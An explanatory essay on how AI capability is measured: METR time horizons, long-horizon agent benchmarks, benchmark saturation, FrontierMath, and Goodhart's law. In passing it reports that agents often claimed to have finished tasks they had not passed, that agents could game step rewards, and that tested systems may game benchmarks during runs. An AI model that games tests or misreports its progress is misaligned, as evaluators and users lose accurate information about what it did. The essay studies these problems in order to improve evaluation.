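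METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR then runs each agent six times on every task, within limits on time and the amount of text, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

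The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from 100% success towards zero as the logarithm of human time rises. It can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted success rate, and b sets how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and b = 1. The curve gives 80% success at 1 hour and 20% at 16 hours, so the agent's 80% time horizon is 1 hour. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

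The hours in a 4-hour horizon describe how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent could also run all night without making progress. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), separates a task's horizon (how many steps it requires) from two properties that people often confuse with it: how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions.

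METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

The 50% success rate should also be read as an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completes could rely on it for those. The times are based on people who were new to each project, so a 2-hour task may take much less time for someone who works on that software every day.

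### How far human time measures difficulty

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks don't involve other people or agents, and in most of them a single mistake carries no penalty.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

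Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes forecasts that extend a straight line on METR's chart less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the ranking of models.

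### Where the tasks run out

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a news report, says that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, because tasks far below the horizon provide little information about where it lies. Suppose a model reliably solves three of the five longest tasks and never solves the other two. If the five are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on such tasks runs from about 15% to 95%. Running the model a hundred more times on the same five tasks wouldn't narrow the interval.

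METR's published intervals are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the task suite as nearly saturated.

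On 20 November 2026, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new task suite includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

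These results extend the chart well past 16 hours, but the lengths of the added tasks are again estimates. Models also did worse on tasks that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### What longer baselines would cost

Measuring how long people take on tasks, instead of estimating it, quickly gets expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives $150 an hour as the rate METR assumed for skilled work in another study. At that rate, getting three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost METR $18,000 for every hour the average task takes, if half of all attempts failed after taking the full time.

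| | 16-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working time for one attempt | 2 days | 4 weeks |
| Cost of one attempt | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| Cost of six attempts | $14,400 | $144,000 |
| Cost for 20 tasks | $288,000 | $2,880,000 |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in about a year. Each year, an evaluator who wanted to keep up with the best models would need about ten times the previous year's budget for the same number of tasks. The increase would probably be larger, because more people give up on a four-week task than on a two-day one. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, each 160-hour task would cost $288,000. Dropouts also distort the measured task times, since METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who finish are likely to be faster than those who don't.

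Money might solve this part of the problem, but the measurements arguably also become less valid as they become more expensive. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. A programmer with a four-week project asks colleagues about old decisions, shows the customer a draft and changes the plan when the customer dislikes it. Removing all this lets every participant do the task under the same conditions, but the task no longer resembles most four-week projects. People who want to know how AI will affect research or the economy may also care more about how much faster people work with it than about the longest task it can do alone. On this view, human baselines eventually stop being worth their cost.

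The argument is strongest for work that depends on other people. Some long projects are self-contained, such as rewriting a program in another language, and cost is the only serious objection to evaluating AI systems on those.

An AI model calibrated on tasks with known human times could instead estimate how difficult each task is. This would be cheap, but nobody could directly check its estimates for tasks longer than any that people have done under test conditions. Fithian's result also suggests that a relationship between human time and AI difficulty that holds for tasks of one length may not hold for tasks of another.

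Evaluators can also use records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice, and that the horizon at 80% success for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These tasks are realistic, but employees choose which ones to give to an AI. If they mostly choose short tasks, the data may reflect their habits as much as the model's limits.

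A third possibility is to measure how much AI speeds people up. METR ran randomised trials in which experienced developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. Models from early 2025 slowed the developers down, and later ones appeared to speed them up. According to METR, the true speed-up was probably larger than the later trial measured, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to help with. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define.

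METR has since tried comparing costs by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The first test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. As The Decoder reports, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, and the six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR didn't have to hire people to repeat the work, but its estimate of the human cost relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The method also works only for projects whose progress can be measured with a single number.

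### How errors compound

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this doesn't imply that they are bad at working for a long time. Suppose an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%, even though the fourth repair is no harder than the first.

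By the same arithmetic, small improvements in reliability can greatly lengthen time horizons. An agent that gets each stage right 98% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 35 stages in a row. At 99%, its chance doesn't fall below even until 69 stages. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

Two other things can lower success on long tasks. The individual stages may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may get in its way, for example by filling its context with irrelevant text or leaving faults in the code. To separate these from ordinary compounding, Peng and colleagues suggest testing the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point where everything before it is correct. If qᵢ is the success rate on stage i, the expected success rate on the whole task is

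P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The evaluator then lets the agent attempt the whole task without help and records its success rate, P_observed. The horizon residual is

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. The agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on the separate repairs. A residual of zero means compounding accounts for the whole decline. The residual can also be negative, because an agent may learn something from the first repair that helps with the second.

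Estimating the residual takes many full runs. If the trials are independent, 100 trials of each repair and 100 of the whole task give a standard error of about 0.32 in this example. The residual's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.0, so the agent could do anywhere from two to nearly eight times worse than expected. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, which are also the most expensive part.

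A positive residual also doesn't show what caused it. The agent may make a mistake in the first repair that shows up only in the third. The prepared starting points can also mislead, because they may give the agent information it would otherwise have had to find. Peng and colleagues recommend follow-up experiments, such as clearing the agent's conversation history partway through to see whether it does better.

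### Building on earlier work

Two benchmarks compare agents that start each task from correct code with agents that have to build on their own changes. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier repairs with the correct human ones before each new bug. In the other, the agent had to continue from its own repairs.

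The share of bugs fixed fell from 58.9% to 36.5%, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing their context. Later bugs weren't harder in themselves. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61% of the first bugs in chains of three and 76% of the third, but when it built on its own repairs, it fixed 62% and 28%. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average.

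In the standard set-up, agents failed on later bugs 663 times, and in 318 of those cases the same agent could fix the bug when it started from correct code. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier. In one project, the human repair covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report mentioned, and a later test failed because it relied on the missing changes. Some of these failures may not be the agents' fault, because the bugs come from SWE-bench and similar collections, whose tests are sometimes flawed.

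The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Compounding alone predicts about 20% (0.589³), close to the first figure. A rough horizon residual for whole chains would be ln(20/17), or about 0.16. Most of the lost repairs were therefore probably in chains that the agent wouldn't have completed anyway. The agent's inherited faults make little difference to an employer who needs every bug fixed, but matter much more to one who wants as many fixed as possible. That employer could gain a lot by having somebody correct each repair before the agent goes on.

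*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger pieces of work. It has 98 development goals from seven software projects, and each goal involves changes to 27 files on average. Agents scored above 80% when they started each goal from correct code, but the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, when they had to keep building on their own code.

These scores combine recall, the share of required tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass, so they aren't success rates. A typical goal has 17 tests to fix and about 6,200 to keep working. An agent that fixes 14 of the 17 and breaks nothing scores 90%. If it also breaks 14 of the 6,200, its score drops to 64%. An unrepaired fault can lower the score again at later goals. In continuous development, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of goals with every test passing,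 at 13.37%.

Recall kept rising almost steadily as the projects went on, but precision levelled off. Agents could still add features, but they increasingly failed to keep the old ones working. The 80% and 38% can't go directly into the residual formula, which takes success rates. Still, the difficulty of the goals can't explain the gap, because the same agents did well on the same goals when they started from correct code.

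*SWE-Residual* (2026) suggests that leftover code can hurt an agent's performance even when the agent did not write it. Five agents took over work that other agents had left behind, and all did worse than from a clean start, by 19 to 52 percentage points. On one set of tasks, the inherited code already passed a median of 98.4% of the tests, yet the agents completed at most 33.5% of the tasks.

### Partial credit and automatically built tasks

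Partial credit, which OSWorld 2.0 also gives, can distinguish between agents that hardly ever finish a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided each of 46 command-line tasks into smaller goals, with points for each. Of 782 runs by 17 models, only 50 earned at least 95% of the points, but another 491 earned a meaningful share. Kimi K2.6 never reached 95%, though it came close on five tasks. Counting only perfect scores would have left ten models tied at zero.

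Whoever sets milestones has to decide in advance what progress looks like, so an agent that takes an unusual but sensible route may score few points until the end. Chen and colleagues also warn that developers may train agents on step-by-step rewards based on the same assumptions about progress as the tests. The agents could then get better at collecting points without finishing more work.

In its successor benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same team also tries to make long tasks easier to build. For 30 of the 77 tasks, the researchers run a working scientific or engineering program under different settings. The agent sees the results for six settings and has to write a program that behaves the same way, which a scorer then tests on three hidden settings. The original program supplies all the correct results, so nobody has to write an answer key.

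Each run can last up to three hours, with a check every 30 minutes. On the 30 new tasks, the average score was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 without it. The checks showed that 42% of successes came after the first hour, so a shorter limit would have underrated the slower models. Agents judged their own progress poorly, and 92% of their claims to have finished came from runs that never passed.

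GPT-6 Astra did best, reaching 95% of the points on 37 of the 77 tasks, but its results also show a weakness of the automatic method. It solved 24 of the 30 new tasks but only 13 of the 47 others, and its successes on the new tasks took a median of 26 minutes. Copying the behaviour of an existing program may suit the strongest models. Such tasks also don't require deciding what the program should do, which takes much of the time on many real projects.

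The three hours are the agent's running time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons. The two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable either, because the second allowed twice as much time and corrected faults in the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in the corresponding part of the second. Running agents can be expensive even without human baselines. Li and colleagues estimate that one pass through all 77 tasks with Astra cost about $30,600, before any discount for repeated text.

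### Simulated businesses

A simulated business has no final task to complete. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops. The agent researches products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns, and is scored mainly on the money and other assets it has at the end. Bad decisions have lasting effects. For example, an agent that spends too much on stock in March may be unable to pay its costs in April.

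In earlier simulations, such as Vending-Bench, language models played the suppliers, so an agent could get a good deal through luck or by manipulating them. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules decide what customers buy and which offers suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. Old messages disappear from the agent's context as the year goes on, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes.

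GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, finishing with an average of ¥1,431,425 over five runs, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers and, for 16 of the 18 models, found no clear sign that the model got better prices as the year went on. A test of separate short tasks couldn't have shown this failure to learn from experience. The researchers are from Alibaba, whose Qwen model came first among the open-weight models.

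Such a simulation needs no answer key and can run for as long as its designers like, but it measures success in a market they invented. Although the products and suppliers come from real platform data, the customers respond only to factors in the demand model, so an agent that invented a new kind of product could not sell it. A simulated year is also not necessarily a year's work. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns, slightly more than one per simulated day, though it could use several tools in each turn.

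Without a human result, it is also hard to know whether turning ¥100,000 into ¥1.4 million is impressive or easy. An experienced shopkeeper could play the same simulated year for comparison. If she needed 1,000 turns at two minutes each, she would finish in about 33 hours, which would cost $5,000 at METR's assumed rate. That would be far cheaper than watching her run a real shop for a year, though her score would partly depend on how quickly she learned the simulation's rules.

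## How tests stop telling models apart

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, unlike a simulated shop, which can always earn more money. When the best models all come close to that maximum, evaluators can no longer tell from the scores which model is better, and they call the benchmark saturated. METR's task suite reached a similar limit once models could complete nearly all of its tasks.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from chance and their scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, a test on which the five best models all score between 95% and 96% is probably saturated. If they all score 2% or 3%, the test has stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when a better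 one arrives.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how closely the top models bunch together. Let s₁ be the best model's score and s₅ the fifth-best model's, both between 0 and 1. R is the gap between them divided by its standard error, and S is the saturation index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap widens, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

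n_eff is the effective number of test items. A standard error is usually calculated with the actual number, n, but the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. Using n would give the largest benchmarks very low values of S even for small gaps, so Akhtar and colleagues use √n by default.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%. With an effective size of √400 = 20, the standard error of the gap is 9.5 percentage points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.42, and S is about 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error is 2.1 points, R is 1.89 and S is about 0.03, which counts as low saturation. Even then, the gap is just short of the 1.96 standard errors usually required for statistical significance.

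When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the index also sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same band, though most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

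S also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. If five models score between 10% and 12% on 400 items, S is 0.96, higher than in the example with 92% and 88%.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. All 60 are text-based, and many come from the reports that AI companies publish with new models.

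When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the benchmarks' properties together, age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The age trend was weak on its own and wasn't statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Part of the size effect follows from the formula, because a larger n raises R for the same gap in scores.

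The study found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though developers can't train on private benchmarks' secret questions. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, four picked at random would all escape about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private ones had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

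Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed more durable than others of a similar age.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath had expert authors and secret problems, yet its hardest part lasted only 14 months. It is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site known in English as QbitAI, recounts much of the benchmark's history. Epoch released the first problems in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks barely separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the leading models solved less than 2%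 of the problems.

As models improved, Epoch added 50 research-level problems in July 2025 and called them Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program could check. The best model scored about 5% at launch, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

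Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the test. A model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run Python code, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

Scores rose steadily at first. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, but only by one problem, a margin that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* called not statistically significant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 19% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

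OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

Many FrontierMath problems turned out to be faulty. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another, and adjusted earlier scores. In May, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. According to QbitAI, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 identified suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one.

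Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If no correct solution to those 19 problems could have earned credit, correct solutions could have earned at most 62% on the original 50. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean that it had solved roughly 60% of the sound problems. This is the extreme case, because some of the errors may have been less serious. Still, the corrections probably account for part of the jump to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on the corrected set.

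Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected Tier 4 set, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Scores exclude two public problems out of the 43, so Astra solved 40 of 41. One of those was the last problem that no model had solved before. Models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated.

### Mastery and loss of resolution

Tier 4's saturation is good evidence that AI can master tasks that developers can score. Experts supplied hard problems and an automatic check, and the best score rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months. This evidence applies to problems with a short, checkable answer that a specialist had already found.

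Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved. He said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Similar comparisons for the other problems would be better evidence of mastery than the score.

Tier 4 can now do little to distinguish the strongest models. Astra leads Fable 5 by only three problems, or about 1.4 standard errors. A future model could solve all 41 problems and still be fairly unreliable. By the 3/n rule for random tests, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 7% of such problems.

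When a test stops telling models apart, the models have often mastered the task. Pocket calculators all get full marks on three-digit multiplication, so that test can't rank them, but nobody doubts that they can multiply. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation as neutral and see a problem only when high scores don't reflect mastery.

Evaluators can check whether models have mastered a kind of problem or adapted to a particular test set by writing new problems to the same specification. If the models still score about 97%, they have probably mastered that kind of problem. If their scores drop sharply, they had adapted to the old set. Evaluators can also examine the remaining failures, because a model may lose points for disagreeing with a wrong answer key. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, flawed tests probably held scores down near 80%, which could easily have been mistaken for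 the limit of the models' ability.

### Harder problems, and more of them

Adding problems would help a test tell models apart, but it takes a great many when scores are near 100%. If one model solves 97% of problems and another solves 98%, a test needs about 1,900 problems before that difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. On a harder test, the same models might score 45% and 55%, and about 190 problems would be enough.

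If a mathematician spends three weeks on each problem at this level, even 190 take about 11 years of work, and 1,900 take about 110. Tier 4 was an attempt to make FrontierMath harder, but the best score on it passed 80% within about a year of its launch.

Akhtar and colleagues also suggest replacing items regularly and keeping a rotating part of the test hidden. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to one fixed set. However, evaluators then have to rerun older models on the new items, or they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier set.

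### Several benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. It uses a method from item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The basic curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting the curve means finding the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. With a = 1, three models might get these results:

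| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 50% | 2% |
| C = 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C = 4 | 98% | 50% |

The easy benchmark clearly separates the weakest model from the middle one, and the hard benchmark separates the middle one from the strongest. If the weakest model took only the easy test and the strongest took only the hard one, the middle model's results on both would still put all three on one scale. Saturated benchmarks therefore remain useful for placing older models.

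The method can't measure a model that is near the ceiling on every benchmark in the index, so somebody still has to supply harder tests. Faulty problems also distort the result. The basic curve assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%, so if faulty problems capped scores on the original Tier 4 at 62%, the best models would look weaker than they were.

A single scale also hides differences between abilities. Two models can have the same capability score even if one is better at mathematics and the other at using a computer. The software company MindStudio makes this objection while reporting that Astra beat the index's previous high of 163. That number is meaningful only relative to other models' scores and isn't a percentage.

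### Problems that nobody has solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses no answer key. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 open ones. He chose only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

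A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has no internet access. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the required statement and rechecks the proof with the Lean kernel, so a model can't pass by hiding a "sorry" or changing a definition.

Other benchmarks of unsolved problems, including Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with a certain property. Epoch says its checking programs take a lot of work to write, and in July 2026 it removed two problems because their checkers would have missed too many correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Lean largely avoids this last difficulty, because a model can also score by proving that a conjecture is false.

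In the official runs, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores give a saturation index of about 0.78, so the benchmark would have counted as highly saturated on the day of its release, even though scores had stagnated near zero.

Astra solved three more problems in attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, including one where it disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The 3% score therefore depends heavily on the $300 limit.

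The requirement to use Lean also lowers scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model might find a correct argument within the budget and then run out of money while formalising it.

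Unsolved problems can also run out. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from the manuscripts OpenAI released that month. Later models may see these solutions in training. Epoch addresses this by dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. If all 17 were dropped, 51 would remain, and Astra's official score on those would be zero. The test would become smaller and harder with each round of solutions, which makes stagnation more likely than saturation.

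### Who can write and check the next tests

Experts already struggle to write reliable tests at the level of FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, yet Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of them. AI models helped find the errors, but a review that looks mainly at problems where models disagree with the answer key may miss errors in the key that the models also make. Checks by mathematicians reduce this risk only for the problems they examine.

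With unsolved problems, the experts don't need to know the answer. They state a question precisely and judge whether it is worth answering, and a program marks the answers. This works for conjectures that can be stated in Lean and for engineering problems where a program can measure the quality of a design. Forecasts can work too, if the evaluator is willing to wait for the event.

Elsewhere, evaluators still depend on human judges. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, the challenge that requires complete written proofs for research problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and the submissions received at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Unlike Lean, the referees could also judge novelty and clarity, but grading each new system would require the same effort again.

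AI systems might eventually write the harder tests themselves, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Someone also has to decide which questions matter. Bloom calls his selection very personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), one of his favourite topics. A different mathematician would have chosen different problems, which might have changed a model's score.

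Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and finding problems is often the harder part of research. Marking a proof as correct also doesn't show how important its ideas are. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he regards them as placeholders until other mathematicians have studied the proofs properly.

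## How optimising for a score weakens it

A benchmark can become less informative long before models reach its ceiling, because developers use its scores to choose and train their models. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, writing that a pattern found in economic data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

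Models with higher benchmark scores are usually more capable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which such a relationship can break down.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a score contains error. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score selects partly for ability and partly for luck.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure holds for ordinary scores but not for extreme ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a rise from 40% to 60% probably means that a model repairs more software correctly. But a rise above about 84% would probably come from fitting the tests, because some of them are flawed.

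Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a score without changing the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades. A developer who trains a model on the test answers does much the same. In a milder case, a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's score by teaching it the answer format a benchmark requires.

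Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody with different goals from the person who relies on the measure. The operators of a leaderboard want an accurate ranking, but each company on it wants its own model near the top. (The tested system can also play this part, by gaming the test during a run.)

### The arithmetic of selection

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model's score M is its true ability G plus random noise, and that both ability and noise follow bell curves. If the average ability of the versions under test is μ, then the expected ability of a version with score M is

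μ + r(M − μ), where r = (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

Suppose a developer's versions have an average ability of 70%, and ability and noise each have a standard deviation of two points. Then r is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and a version that scores 76% has an expected ability of 73%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can supply this correction. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between score and ability may change abruptly.

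If all the versions are equally good, r is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer among 20 equally good versions will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. With five versions the figure is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0.

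A 70% score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Lambert reports smaller differences between repeated runs of the same test, from about 0.2 points on the knowledge test MMLU to 1.5 on the science test GPQA, but these don't include the variation from the choice of questions. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so their errors aren't fully independent and the real bias is smaller than 3.7 points.

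Selection can still improve the model. In the example where abilities vary, the highest-scoring of 20 versions would score about 75.3% but have an expected ability of 72.6%, which is still better than the average version. The developer can correct the inflated score by testing that version again on new questions.

The correction can fail badly if large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors have a thick enough tail, the highest scores can go to lower-quality work. For instance, the scores of most entries in a coding contest might be off by a point or two, while a few entries gain 40 points by exploiting a bug in the scorer. A judge who chose the highest-scoring entry would probably choose one of those few.

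### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can happen by accident. Developers collect much of their data from the web, which contains many benchmark questions and discussions of them. Lambert's team found that several popular open training sets overlapped with benchmarks. One of these, NuminaMath, contained questions from the MATH mathematics test.

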